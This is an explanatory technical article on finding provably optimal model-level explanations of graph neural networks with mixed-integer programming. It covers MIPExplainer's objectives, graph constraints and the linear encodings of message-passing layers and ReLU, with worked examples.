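# Provably optimal explanations of graph neural networks by mixed-integer programming

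## Graph networks, their explanations and integer programs

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes with features and edges that join pairs of nodes. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity or boiling point, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A trained GNN contains many numerical weights, and a chemist can learn almost nothing from reading them about which chemical groups drive a prediction. One way to explain the network is to find the graph with the highest score for a class, such as "mutagenic", and study that graph to see what the network has learned. Mixed-integer programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation, can find this graph and prove that no other graph of the same size scores higher.

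### From a graph to a score

The network takes two matrices as input. The feature matrix X has one row per node. MUTAG, a standard collection of compounds labelled by their mutagenic effect on a bacterium, has seven kinds of atom, so each row of X has seven entries, with a 1 for the atom's element and 0 for the other six. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise.

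Most GNNs then work by message passing. A message-passing layer computes new features for each node from the node's present features and those of its neighbours. GraphSAGE is a widely used architecture of this type, and Gaines, Zhu and Bi (2025), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming*, build their explanation method around a simple form of it. With the usual activation function, one layer is:

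x′ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢW₁ + AᵢXW₂ + b)

Here xᵢ is the row of X for node i, and Aᵢ is the matching row of A. Because Aᵢ has a 1 for each neighbour and a 0 elsewhere, the product AᵢX adds up the neighbours' features. The weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constant vector b are learned in training and then stay fixed. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

In a toy example, three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, have single features of value 1, 2 and 4. With W₁ = 1, W₂ = −½ and b = 0, the layer subtracts half the sum of the neighbours' values from each node's own value, then applies ReLU. Node 1 gets 1 − 1 = 0. Node 2 gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Node 3 gets 4 − 1 = 3. Without the edge between nodes 2 and 3, the same layer would give 0, 1.5 and 4.

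A second layer of the same form brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and each later layer reaches one step further. The last of these layers still outputs one row of numbers per node, and graphs differ in size, so a pooling layer condenses the rows into a single vector for the whole graph, here by adding them up. In the toy case the pooled value is 3 with the edge and 5.5 without it. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, a GNN gives the same answer however the nodes are numbered. Ordinary dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, then process the pooled vector. The final dense layer returns a logit for each class, which is a raw score that can be positive or negative. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

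### Explaining one prediction or a whole class

Most work on explaining GNNs concerns single predictions. If the network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, an instance-level explanation identifies the atoms and bonds responsible. GNNExplainer, an early tool for this, learns a mask over the graph's edges and features that preserves the prediction, and reports the parts with high mask values. Someone who wants to know whether the network has learned sensible chemistry would have to read many such explanations.

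A model-level explanation describes what a network responds to in a class as a whole, rather than in a particular input. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea for GNNs in *XGNN*. They conceded that such explanations are less precise than instance-level ones, but need less human checking. At the end of that year, the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) listed XGNN as the only existing model-level method.

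The idea came from image classifiers. Researchers start from random pixels, hold the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the score for "dog", until the image looks vaguely like a dog. This does not work for graphs because an edge is either absent (0) or present (1). No small change leads from 0 to 1, so the score has no gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix A.

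Trying every graph is also impractical. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ ways to fill in the adjacency matrix, about 35 trillion, and choosing one of seven elements for each atom multiplies that by about 282 million. Many of these are the same graph with its nodes numbered differently, but ten nodes can be numbered in only about 3.6 million ways, so more than 10¹⁵ different graphs remain. The number is larger still for the average MUTAG compound, which has about 18 atoms.

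XGNN handles the missing gradient with reinforcement learning. It trains a second neural network, the generator, to build a graph one edge at a time, starting for instance from a single carbon atom. At each step the generator assigns probabilities to the possible moves, which are to add an edge between two existing nodes or an edge to a new node of some type. After each move, the method computes a reward with three parts. The first is the probability that the GNN under study gives to the target class, minus the probability from random guessing. The second comes from completing the partial graph several times (ten, in the experiments) and averaging the results, so that the reward also reflects the graphs the move could lead to. The third is a penalty for breaking hand-written rules, such as the limit that valency sets on an atom's bonds. The method undoes any move whose total reward is negative,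 and training makes the generator more likely to choose moves with higher rewards.

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) does without the second network. It keeps a table of probabilities, one for each possible edge and each node type, and treats the explanation as a random draw from that table. It adjusts the probabilities to raise a score, which is the target logit plus a term that rewards resemblance to the average training graph of the class. To obtain gradients, it replaces the binary edges with continuous values between 0 and 1 during the search. It draws a batch of these relaxed graphs, runs them through the GNN, and updates the probabilities using the average gradient of the score. At the end it samples an ordinary graph from the final probabilities. Later methods mostly vary the generator. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025), for example, uses a generative adversarial network,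 which trains a generator against another network that is trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones.

These searches all return a graph and its score, which is a lower bound on the best possible score. Judging how far the graph falls short of the best also requires an upper bound, which neither XGNN nor GNNInterpreter computes. Gradient ascent can settle on a local maximum, a point better than everything near it but not the best overall, and a reinforcement learner can settle on a mediocre strategy. Gaines and colleagues add that both methods depend on random draws and on settings such as learning rates. Two runs on the same network can therefore yield different graphs, with no sound basis for choosing between them.

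This matters because people use explanations to draw conclusions about the GNN. Yuan and colleagues trained a GNN to tell graphs with cycles from graphs without, then used XGNN to search for the best "cyclic" graph on at most three nodes. The GNN gave the resulting graph a probability of only 0.75. Perhaps the GNN is never very sure about such small graphs, or perhaps the search missed a better one. Yuan and colleagues could report that no three-node graph does better, and anyone can check that, since only four graphs exist on three unlabelled nodes. With ten labelled nodes, there would be too many candidates to settle the question by listing them.

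### Integer programs and proved bounds

Integer programming supplies the missing upper bound. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Removing the whole-number requirement gives the relaxation, an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many thousands of variables.

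Here is a small example from Wu (2026), in *Integer Programming*, a set of MIT lecture slides:

maximise 5x₁ + 8x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, with x₁ and x₂ whole numbers, zero or larger

The optimum of the relaxation is x₁ = 2.25 and x₂ = 3.75, with value 41.25. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives (2, 4), which breaks the second constraint, since 10 + 36 = 46. Rounding both down gives (2, 3), which satisfies the constraints but has value 34. The true optimum is (0, 5), with value 40, which is far from the relaxed solution.

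So the relaxation is a poor guide to where the best whole-number solution is, but it does give an upper bound on its value. Every whole-number solution is also a solution of the relaxation, so none can be worth more than 41.25, and since the objective takes only whole values here, none can be worth more than 41. Someone who has found (3, 3), worth 39, therefore knows that it is within 2 of the best. The standard way to close the remaining gap is branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones (x₂ at most 3, or x₂ at least 4), relaxes each in turn, and discards any whose upper bound is no higher than the value of the best solution found so far. In this example, it ends with upper and lower bounds of 40, which is therefore the best value.

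Explaining a GNN this way means replacing x₁ and x₂ with the entries of A and X. Each possible edge becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. Other variables represent the values inside the network, and linear constraints force them to equal exactly what the layers would compute from the input. The objective is a score built from the logits. The relaxation allows impossible inputs, such as 0.4 of a bond between two atoms, but its optimum is an upper bound on the score of every real graph of that size.

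GNNInterpreter also lets edges take fractional values, but unlike the linear relaxation, it can't guarantee that it has found the maximum. It runs its soft graphs through the real network, whose score has many local maxima, and climbs towards a nearby one. The score there puts no limit on how high the others are. The linear relaxation also loosens the constraints that describe the network, so every local maximum is a global one and a solver can be certain of finding it. However, the resulting upper bound may be far above the score of any real graph. Tightening it can take a very long time because integer programming is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance.

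### How the idea reached graph networks

Linear constraints can describe a neural network exactly if its activation function is piecewise linear. ReLU has two pieces, and one binary variable per unit can record which applies. Fischetti and Jo (2017) set out such a model in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, noting that others had independently proposed a similar one for a different purpose. They used it to solve a problem very close to the one for graphs, computing the image that most activates each unit in a small handwritten-digit recognition network with three hidden layers of eight units. With good bounds on the variables, each problem took under a second to solve. A preliminary gradient-based search on the same task had often failed to activate the unit at all.

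Fischetti and Jo, though, could see no pattern in the images, and since each image was provably optimal, they could not blame a weak search. This is an early warning that the best input may not be informative to a person.

A GNN on a fixed graph is no harder to encode than a dense network, because A is constant. If the graph is unknown, however, the layer formula multiplies A by X, and this product of two unknowns is not linear. Mc Donald's master's thesis at Delft, *Mixed Integer (Non-) Linear Programming Formulations of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), gives an exact MILP for GraphSAGE with summed neighbours (the original architecture samples some of a node's neighbours, and Mc Donald uses them all). It also gives a harder formulation, which keeps products of variables, for the graph convolutional network, another common architecture. Mc Donald developed these formulations for molecular design.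 Chemists had been searching trained GNNs for promising molecules with genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation, which can stop at a local optimum, and Mc Donald wanted a molecule guaranteed to have the best predicted boiling point. An article by McDonald, Tsay and colleagues followed in 2023.

*Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (Zhang, Walz and colleagues, 2023) mentions one earlier project that used integer programming on a GNN to help verify a job scheduler, but credits the thesis as the first to apply it directly. A graph's N nodes can be numbered in N! ways, and a solver treats each numbering as a separate solution, so the paper introduces constraints that remove most of the duplicates without losing any graph. Chemistry has remained the main use, and later examples include *Combining Graph Neural Networks and Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Molecular Inference*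 (2025).

Gaines and colleagues built MIPExplainer by combining the layer constraints from the thesis with the numbering constraints from Zhang's group and replacing the boiling point with a class score. The user chooses the number of nodes and an objective, and an off-the-shelf solver returns a graph and an upper bound on the score of any graph of that size. If the graph's score equals the bound, the graph is optimal. If time runs out first, the gap between them shows the most by which the graph could fall short of the optimum.

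The guarantee of optimality is better suited to explaining a network than to designing molecules. Zhang and colleagues point out that their optimum is optimal for the trained network, not for the true chemical property. This is a weakness for a designer, because the molecule with the best predicted boiling point may exploit an error in the network and boil at a quite different temperature. But such errors are part of what an explanation of the network should reveal. Fischetti and Jo had made the same observation about their digit images, which were meant to fit the quirks of the given network.

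## Choosing the objective and the graphs allowed

A solver's proof that a graph is optimal holds only for one objective and one set of allowed graphs. Zhang and colleagues write the general problem as a search for the X and A with the best network output, subject to any equations and inequalities the user sets. The user has to get these choices right, because a proof of optimality is just as rigorous when the objective is misleading.

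### Why a single logit misleads

The simplest objective is the logit of the target class, which GNNInterpreter maximises along with its similarity term. Gaines and colleagues show how this can fail, using graphs from Shapes, a synthetic dataset that Wang and Shen made to test GNNInterpreter. A star is a central node joined to several outer nodes, and a wheel is a star whose outer nodes also form a ring. Gaines and colleagues trained a GNN to tell stars from wheels and plotted both logits for every training graph. The GNN classified every graph correctly, but the graph with the largest wheel logit was a star whose star logit was even larger.

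Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so the size of one logit means little unless compared with the others.

The same failure appears in the full Shapes network, which also has classes for grids, lollipops (a fully connected cluster with a tail) and random graphs. The table gives the logits that Gaines and colleagues report for four five-node graphs. Each graph is the proven optimum for one shape under their objective, which compares logits.

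| Graph optimised for | Lollipop logit | Wheel logit | Grid logit | Star logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipop | −2.8 | −25.6 | −5.1 | −19.4 |
| Wheel | −6.2 | 13.1 | 10.3 | −40.3 |
| Grid | −1.3 | −19.8 | 9.6 | −20.3 |
| Star | −16.8 | −67.7 | −72.1 | 12.9 |

In the table, the grid graph has the highest lollipop logit, and the wheel graph has the highest grid logit. The lollipop graph's own lollipop logit is negative, but the network still classifies it as a lollipop because its logits for the other three shapes are lower.

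### The margin and the probability

A remedy that subtracts all the rival logits from the target logit would let a graph score well by making one rival logit very low. With a target logit of 2 and rivals at 3 and −50, the score is 2 − 3 + 50 = 49, even though the network assigns the graph to a rival class. A graph with a target logit of 5 and both rivals at 0 is a far better example of the target class but scores only 5.

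Gaines and colleagues therefore subtract only the largest rival. If t is the target class and fᵢ(G) is the logit of class i for graph G, their class-representative objective is to maximise the margin:

m(G) = fₜ(G) − max fᵢ(G), with the maximum taken over all classes i other than t

A positive margin means that the network assigns G to the target class.

XGNN maximises the target's probability instead. With two classes the optimum is the same, because the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which increases with m. In *Augmenting optimization-based molecular design with graph neural networks*, Zhang, Campos and colleagues (2023) note this equivalence and maximise the difference between the two logits when searching for molecules that a GNN classifies as smelling of banana or garlic.

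With three or more classes, the two objectives can favour different graphs. Suppose one graph has a target logit of 2 and other logits of 0 and 0, while another has a target logit of 2 and other logits of 0.2 and −5. The first has the larger margin, 2 against 1.8, but the second has the higher target probability, 0.86 against 0.79, because only one of its other classes has appreciable probability. With K classes and margin m, the log-odds of the target, ln(p/(1 − p)), always lie between m − ln(K − 1) and m, so the graph with the largest margin falls short of the best possible log-odds by at most ln(K − 1), or about 1.4 for five classes.

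The stronger argument for the margin is numerical. As the margin grows, the probability gets so close to 1 that further increases in the margin barely change it. The best six-atom mutagen that Gaines and colleagues found has logits of 17.7 and −30.4, a margin of 48. Its probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻²¹, so standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The problem would arise at much smaller margins in Gurobi, the commercial solver used in this work, which by default stops once its best solution is within 0.01% of the upper bound. If the objective were a two-class probability, Gurobi could accept any graph with a margin above about 9.2 as optimal.

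This also affects how researchers compare methods. Wang and Shen report an average probability of 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000, over 1,000 GNNInterpreter graphs for each MUTAG class. At that precision, the probability can't show which graph is the clearest example of its class.

### Encoding the largest rival

The maximum in the margin is not a linear function, so it needs its own constraints. Gaines and colleagues introduce a variable y for the largest rival logit and a binary variable dᵢ for each rival class i, which marks the class that attains it. The constraints are:

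y ≥ fᵢ for every rival i
y ≤ fᵢ + (U − Lᵢ)(1 − dᵢ) for every rival i
the dᵢ add up to 1

Here Lᵢ is a known lower bound on the logit fᵢ, and U is the largest of the known upper bounds on the rival logits. The second line is a big-M constraint, which a binary variable switches on or off using a large constant. When dᵢ = 1, the constant drops out and y can be at most fᵢ. When dᵢ = 0, the right-hand side is at least U, so the constraint has no effect. The dᵢ form a one-hot vector (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), so exactly one of these limits is active.

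Suppose two rivals have logits 3 and 1, both known to lie between −10 and 10. The first line requires y ≥ 3. If d marks the rival at 3, the second line requires y ≤ 3, so y = 3. If d marks the rival at 1, the second line requires y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 3, so the solver rejects that choice. The objective fₜ − y is then linear.

The first line is enough for this objective, because maximising fₜ − y lowers y to the largest rival even without the binary variables. The binary variables are needed when a margin enters the objective with a minus sign, as it does when the solver compares two graphs.

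### Graphs near a decision boundary

A class representative is an easy case for the network. To find hard cases, one can search for graphs on the boundary between two classes. In *GNNBoundary*, Wang and Shen (2024) define the boundary between classes 1 and 2 as the set of graphs for which f₁ and f₂ are equal and every other logit is lower. They search for these graphs by gradient descent on relaxed graphs, much as GNNInterpreter does. They found exact equality unattainable in practice, so they accept a graph if the probabilities of both classes fall within a chosen range.

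Gaines and colleagues set the tolerance on the logits. Their boundary objective is:

maximise f₁(G) − max fᵢ(G), with the maximum taken over all classes i other than 1 and 2
subject to f₁(G) − f₂(G) ≤ δ and f₂(G) − f₁(G) ≤ δ

The constraints keep the two logits within δ of each other, and the objective maximizes their margin over the other logits. If the proven maximum is zero or negative, no graph of that size lies on the boundary as Wang and Shen define it, because some third class always scores at least as high.

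With only two classes, there are no other logits to subtract, so the objective reduces to f₁. The solver then chooses among graphs with nearly even probabilities by the value of f₁, even though softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. The resulting graph is still hard for the network to classify, but there is less reason to call it the best one.

Sometimes no graph satisfies the constraints, and a proof of this is also informative. Gaines and colleagues suggest minimising the distance |f₁(G) − f₂(G)| instead of the original objective. If the minimum is greater than δ, no allowed graph comes within δ of a tie. A lower bound above δ also proves this, so the solver does not have to finish.

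A gradient search gives no such answer, because it may fail to find a graph only because its settings were poor. Wang and Shen try to avoid futile searches by first estimating which classes share a boundary. For two classes, they sample pairs of graphs, one from each class, and draw a straight line between their vectors in the last hidden layer. If a large enough share of these lines cross no third class's region, they call the two classes adjacent. But the points on such a line may not correspond to any real graph. Bertrand, Bierling and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in *[RE] GNNBoundary*. They confirmed that the procedure identifies adjacent classes, but found that the search for boundary graphs needed intensive tuning to converge.

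The significance of an infeasibility proof depends on the number of nodes. Only 21 connected graphs exist on five unlabelled nodes, so if the nodes have no distinguishing features, the difference f₁ − f₂ takes at most 21 values. A very small δ may exclude all of them even though the network assigns some of the graphs to each class. Reporting the minimum distance is therefore more informative than reporting only that no graph lies within δ.

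### Pairs of similar graphs

A single graph does not show which of its features matter. The ideal wheel has a hub, a ring and many triangles, and the network might respond to any of them. Gaines and colleagues therefore also search for two similar graphs that the network scores as differently as possible:

maximise m(G₁) − m(G₂)
subject to distance(G₁, G₂) ≤ δ

The distance can be any measure of how much two graphs differ. In the experiments, it is the number of edges added or removed, with a limit of three or four. The edges that differ between G₁ and G₂ form the explanation. The search chooses both graphs instead of looking for changes to one given molecule, so the result does not depend on a choice of example.

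To fit two graphs of n nodes into one program, Gaines and colleagues use a single 2n × 2n adjacency matrix. The top-left block holds the edges of G₁, the bottom-right block holds those of G₂, and constraints set the other two blocks to zero. Since no edge joins the two graphs, no messages pass between them, and the message-passing layers need no new kind of constraint. The pooling layer must change to pool the first n rows separately from the last n. After pooling, the program contains two copies of the dense layers, with the same weights, and two copies of the constraints for the largest rival.

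The second copy needs the binary variables dᵢ because the objective contains −m(G₂), and therefore +y₂, the largest rival logit of G₂. Without an upper limit on y₂, the solver could raise it far above any actual logit and report a difference that no pair of graphs achieves.

Searching for two graphs at once takes a lot of computation. A seven-node graph has 21 possible edges, which gives about two million adjacency matrices. For a pair of these graphs, there are 42 possible edges and more than four trillion combinations before applying the distance limit.

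The objective also does not require either graph to belong to the target class. Removing features of a rival class from G₁ counts as much as adding features of the target class, which is how Gaines and colleagues explain why one pair for the lollipop class had no lollipop features. A user who wants G₁ to belong to the target class can add the linear constraint fₜ(G₁) ≥ y₁, where y₁ is the largest rival logit for G₁.

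### The graphs allowed

All three objectives need a definition of which graphs are allowed. In MIPExplainer, the user fixes the number of nodes n, which Gaines and colleagues describe as the method's only hyperparameter. The formulation also requires bounded node features. Without a bound, a ReLU network's margin could grow without limit as a feature grows, and there might be no optimum.

Other constraints depend on the data:

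- If each node has one of several types, as atoms do, the entries in its row of X are binary and add up to 1.
- If edges have no direction, aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ.
- If no node can have an edge to itself, aᵢᵢ = 0.
- If the graph must be connected, every node except the first has an edge to some node with a smaller number.

For seven nodes, the rules on direction and self-loops reduce the free entries of A from 49 to 21. The connectivity rule works because repeatedly moving from any node to a neighbour with a smaller number must end at the first node. Every connected graph is still allowed, since its nodes can be numbered outwards from a starting node. The rule also helps to remove duplicates by excluding some numberings of the same graph.

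The choice of n can matter a lot. For mutagens, the best margin that Gaines and colleagues found rose from 31 with five atoms to 93 with eight. For non-mutagens it fell from 19 to 16, although the solver ran out of time on the larger cases. Zhang and colleagues describe a formulation for molecules with at most N atoms, in which extra binary variables record which atoms exist. If used for explanation, this formulation would favour the largest mutagen allowed, so the user's limit would still determine the size of the graph.

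Molecules can also be subject to the laws of chemistry. The odour study uses separate binary variables for double and triple bonds and requires, for every atom:

valence = neighbours + hydrogen atoms + double bonds + 2 × triple bonds

Hydrogen atoms are not nodes in this model, so "neighbours" means only non-hydrogen atoms. A carbon atom has valence 4. If it has two neighbours and a double bond to one of them, the equation gives it exactly one hydrogen. The valence of each element is a constant, so the equation is linear and can be added directly to the program as a constraint.

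### Hard rules or penalties

MIPExplainer's experiments on MUTAG used no chemical rules, and the optimal graph for the mutagen class was a set of carbon atoms all bonded to one another, which is impossible for six or more atoms. The most disputed choice in setting up the search is whether and how to prevent such results.

Wang and Shen argue for a penalty that keeps the graph close to the training data. A graph unlike anything in the data may get a high score, they say, without showing how the network reasons about real inputs. Hand-written rules take time and expertise, and for some kinds of data nobody can write them down. GNNInterpreter's similarity term relies instead on what the network has already learned. Written out, the objective is:

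fₜ(G) + μ × similarity(h(G), h̄ₜ)

Here h(G) is the network's internal vector for the graph, h̄ₜ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs of the target class, and the user chooses the weight μ. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. When Wang and Shen removed the similarity term for the mutagen class, the logit rose significantly, but the graph no longer contained a nitro group (NO₂), which is common in the mutagens of MUTAG. With the term, their example graph contained five of them.

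That experiment shows that the penalty changes the answer, but not that the new answer is more faithful to the network. Nitro groups are typical of the training mutagens, and the penalty pulls the graph towards the average mutagen, so it may restore these groups even if the network depends little on them.

Gaines and colleagues object that a large enough gain in the logit can outweigh a penalty, so the penalty guarantees nothing. Tuning the weight μ properly would require knowing the right explanation in advance, and tuning it by eye makes it easier to accept a false explanation that looks plausible. They therefore use no penalties. Their program could include GNNInterpreter's penalties, but only with quadratic terms, which make it harder to solve.

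A hard rule needs no weight, and the proof then means simply that no graph obeying the rule has a larger margin. But a badly chosen rule can exclude the correct answer. For MUTAG, the valence equation above would stop the solver from returning a nitro group, however strongly the network responded to one, if nitrogen has valence 3 as in the odour study. The nitrogen in a nitro group has three neighbours and a double bond to one of the oxygens, so its bonds count as four. Chemists account for this with electric charges on the atoms, which the model does not include.

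Rules can also come from the data. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of atoms of each element, of double and triple bonds, and of rings to the ranges found in the training set, to avoid extreme cases such as a molecule made only of oxygen. These limits keep the search near the data without a weight to tune, but only in the properties counted. Yue and colleagues also use a strict filter in GIN-Graph, which accepts a graph only if it meets preset rules, such as a minimum validation score.

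In the odour study, the first optimal molecules contained long runs of connected nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur atoms, which are often unstable, so Zhang and colleagues banned most such connections. Some results were still impractical, so they added more rules, including a limit of two aromatic rings because large molecules evaporate too little to be smelled. For banana scent, they also required an aromatic ring or a double-bonded oxygen because most banana-scented molecules in the data had one or the other.

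These rules are sensible for designing a molecule, but in an explanation they would hide what the user wants to know. The runs of nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur show that the network had not learned which molecules are stable, and the banana rule adds to the answer a pattern that should have come from the network.

A user can solve the problem with and without a rule and compare the two optimal margins. Adding a constraint can never raise the maximum, so the difference measures how much of the network's highest score depends on graphs that the rule forbids. A difference of zero means that the rule does not lower the maximum, while a large difference means that the network gives its highest scores to graphs that could not occur in practice.

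## Writing message-passing layers as linear constraints

The objective depends on the logits, while the rules on allowed graphs concern A and X. The constraints that link A and X to the logits describe the trained network layer by layer.

### Known and unknown graphs

On a known graph, as Zhang and colleagues note, a message-passing layer is equivalent to a dense layer. In the toy layer described earlier, let pᵢ be node i's value before ReLU. On the path 1–2–3:

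p₁ = x₁ − ½x₂
p₂ = x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₃
p₃ = x₃ − ½x₂

These are weighted sums with constant weights, as in a dense layer. Nodes 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so each has weight 0 in the other's sum. With several features per node, each weight becomes a block of weights: W₁ for a node's effect on itself, W₂ for a neighbour's effect and zeros for every other node.

If the solver chooses the graph, the edge variables enter the sums:

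p₁ = x₁ − ½(a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃)

Since W₁, W₂ and b are constants, the layer's only non-linear parts are the ReLU and the products of two variables, such as a₁₂x₂.

### Multiplying an edge by a feature

An edge variable has only two possible values, so the product ax is either 0 or x. McDonald, Tsay and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Integer Optimisation of Graph Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Molecular Design*, introduce a new variable e for the product and use big-M constraints to switch it between these two values. A slightly tighter version, which Zhang and colleagues adopted in the odour study, uses separate lower and upper bounds on the feature. If L ≤ x ≤ U, the constraints are:

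La ≤ e ≤ Ua
x − U(1 − a) ≤ e ≤ x − L(1 − a)

For a feature between −2 and 3, this gives four inequalities:

e ≥ −2a
e ≤ 3a
e ≥ x − 3(1 − a)
e ≤ x + 2(1 − a)

If the edge is absent, a = 0 and the first two inequalities become 0 ≤ e ≤ 0, so e = 0. The last two become x − 3 ≤ e ≤ x + 2, which e = 0 satisfies for every x between −2 and 3. If the edge is present, a = 1 and the last two inequalities become x ≤ e ≤ x, so e = x. The first two then already hold, because x lies between −2 and 3.

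The bounds have to be valid. If the feature could reach 5, the inequality e ≤ 3a would contradict e = 5 whenever the node had a neighbour. The solver would discard such graphs without warning and might then wrongly certify a worse graph as optimal.

Bounds that are too wide are still valid, but they weaken the relaxation. Gaines and colleagues use a single constant M, with −M as the lower bound and M as the upper bound. In the example, M would have to be at least 3. Both versions give the same result when a is 0 or 1, but they differ when the relaxation uses half an edge. With a = ½ and x = 0, the separate bounds keep e between −1 and 1, while M = 3 allows anything from −1.5 to 1.5. This wider range can raise the relaxation's maximum score, which makes its upper bound less useful. For this reason, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends the smallest valid constant.

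With the tightest valid L and U, the four inequalities are the best possible for a single product. They are a special case of the McCormick envelope, a standard way to enclose a product of two variables. *Exact Mixed-Integer Conic Liftings for Queueing-Based CDN Design* (2026) explains that they describe the convex hull of the true combinations of a, x and e, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Any further linear constraint on these variables would be redundant or exclude a true combination. The relaxation of a whole network can still be loose, because many of its products share edges and features.

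The switch can also be written as two if-then rules, one for each value of the edge variable. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) passes these rules to a solver to check whether an attacker could change a network's prediction by adding or deleting a few edges. Only edges that the attacker may change need a switch. For any other edge, the neighbour's contribution equals its feature. Fixing part of an explanation graph in advance could save variables in the same way.

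One can also apply the switch after the weights. *Combining Graph Neural Networks and Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Molecular Inference* multiplies a neighbour's features by the layer's weights and then switches the result on or off. This takes one product per output feature for each pair of nodes, instead of one per input feature, so a layer that reduces 64 features to 32 needs half as many products.

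### ReLU with one binary variable

For ReLU, a binary variable z records whether the unit is on. If p is the value before ReLU, with L ≤ p ≤ U, and x is the value after it, the constraints are:

x ≥ 0
x ≥ p
x ≤ Uz
x ≤ p − L(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth lines give x = p, and the first line then requires p ≥ 0. If z = 0, the first and third lines give x = 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. So a positive p forces z = 1 and a negative p forces z = 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that these constraints are equivalent to ReLU and use them to check whether small changes to an image can fool a classifier.

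The toy layer shows each case. Its three nodes have fixed features 1, 2 and 4, but suppose now that the solver chooses the edges. Node 2 starts at 2 and can lose at most half of 1 + 4, so p₂ lies between −½ and 2. Writing x′₂ for its value after ReLU, its constraints are:

x′₂ ≥ 0
x′₂ ≥ p₂
x′₂ ≤ 2z₂
x′₂ ≤ p₂ + ½(1 − z₂)

On the path 1–2–3, p₂ = −½. Setting z₂ = 1 would require x′₂ ≤ −½, which contradicts the first line, so z₂ = 0 and x′₂ = 0. Without the edge between nodes 2 and 3, p₂ = 1.5. Setting z₂ = 0 would then require x′₂ to be at most 0 and at least 1.5, so z₂ = 1 and x′₂ = 1.5. Both values of x′₂ match the layer's output.

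Node 1 has p₁ = 0 on the path. Either value of z₁ satisfies the constraints, and both give x′₁ = 0, so the choice has no effect on the rest of the network.

Node 3 needs no binary variable. Its value before ReLU is at least 4 − ½(1 + 2) = 2.5 for every choice of edges, so the equation x′₃ = p₃ is enough. Similarly, if a unit's value before ReLU can never be positive, its output is the constant 0. Modellers therefore introduce a binary variable only for units whose bounds allow both positive and negative values, and *EnerGNN* (2026) still describes this as the standard formulation.

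Gaines and colleagues write ReLU in a slightly different form, which goes back to Fischetti and Jo. They split p into a positive part x and a negative part s:

x − s = p
x ≤ Mz
s ≤ M(1 − z)
x and s both between 0 and M

A value of −0.5 becomes x = 0 and s = 0.5, while a value of 3 becomes x = 3 and s = 0. The binary variable prevents x and s from both being positive. Without it, the solver could write 3 as 10 − 7 and pass 10 to the next layer. Replacing s with x − p turns these constraints into the four given earlier, with M in place of the separate bounds.

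### Pooling, dense layers and the complete program

Sum pooling is linear. Mean pooling divides the sum by the number of nodes n, which the user fixes in advance, so it is linear too. If the solver could choose n, mean pooling would divide one variable by another and need a different encoding. Gaines and colleagues present their mixed-integer program with sum pooling but use mean pooling in their experiments.

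Averaging over a node's neighbours is harder to encode than averaging over the whole graph, because the number of neighbours depends on the edges. Averaging over neighbours, taking their maximum and weighting them by attention all need extra constraints.

The dense layers after pooling use the same ReLU constraints and contain no products with edges. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, treat a dense layer as a message-passing layer on a graph with a single node. The final dense layer has no ReLU, so each logit equals a weighted sum. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the data, needs no new method either. Tjeng and colleagues note that it is a fixed linear function after training.

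Graph Isomorphism Networks, another widely used type of GNN, also fit this scheme. Each layer multiplies a node's own features by a constant, adds the sum of its neighbours' features, and passes the result through a small neural network. Gaines and colleagues encode the sum with the product constraints and, if the small network uses ReLU, encode that network like any other dense network.

All message-passing layers share one set of edge variables because the graph stays the same, but each layer needs its own products of edge variables and features because the features change. McDonald and colleagues identify this as a drawback of the formulation. For n nodes, each layer adds a number of constraints proportional to n² times the number of features.

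### A three-node example in full

A small network shows the whole program at once. It takes graphs with three nodes, each with a single feature that always equals 1. Any of the possible edges may be present, and the graph need not be connected. Its only message-passing layer has two hidden units for each node:

uᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ)
vᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ − 1)

Here kᵢ is the degree of node i, meaning its number of neighbours. In the notation of the layer formula, both entries of W₁ are 0, both entries of W₂ are 1, and b is (0, −1). Sum pooling adds up each unit over the nodes, and the final layer combines the two sums into the margin:

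m = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − 1.5(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

A node's first neighbour adds 1 to the margin. Its second neighbour adds 1 through u but subtracts 1.5 through v, so it lowers the margin by 0.5.

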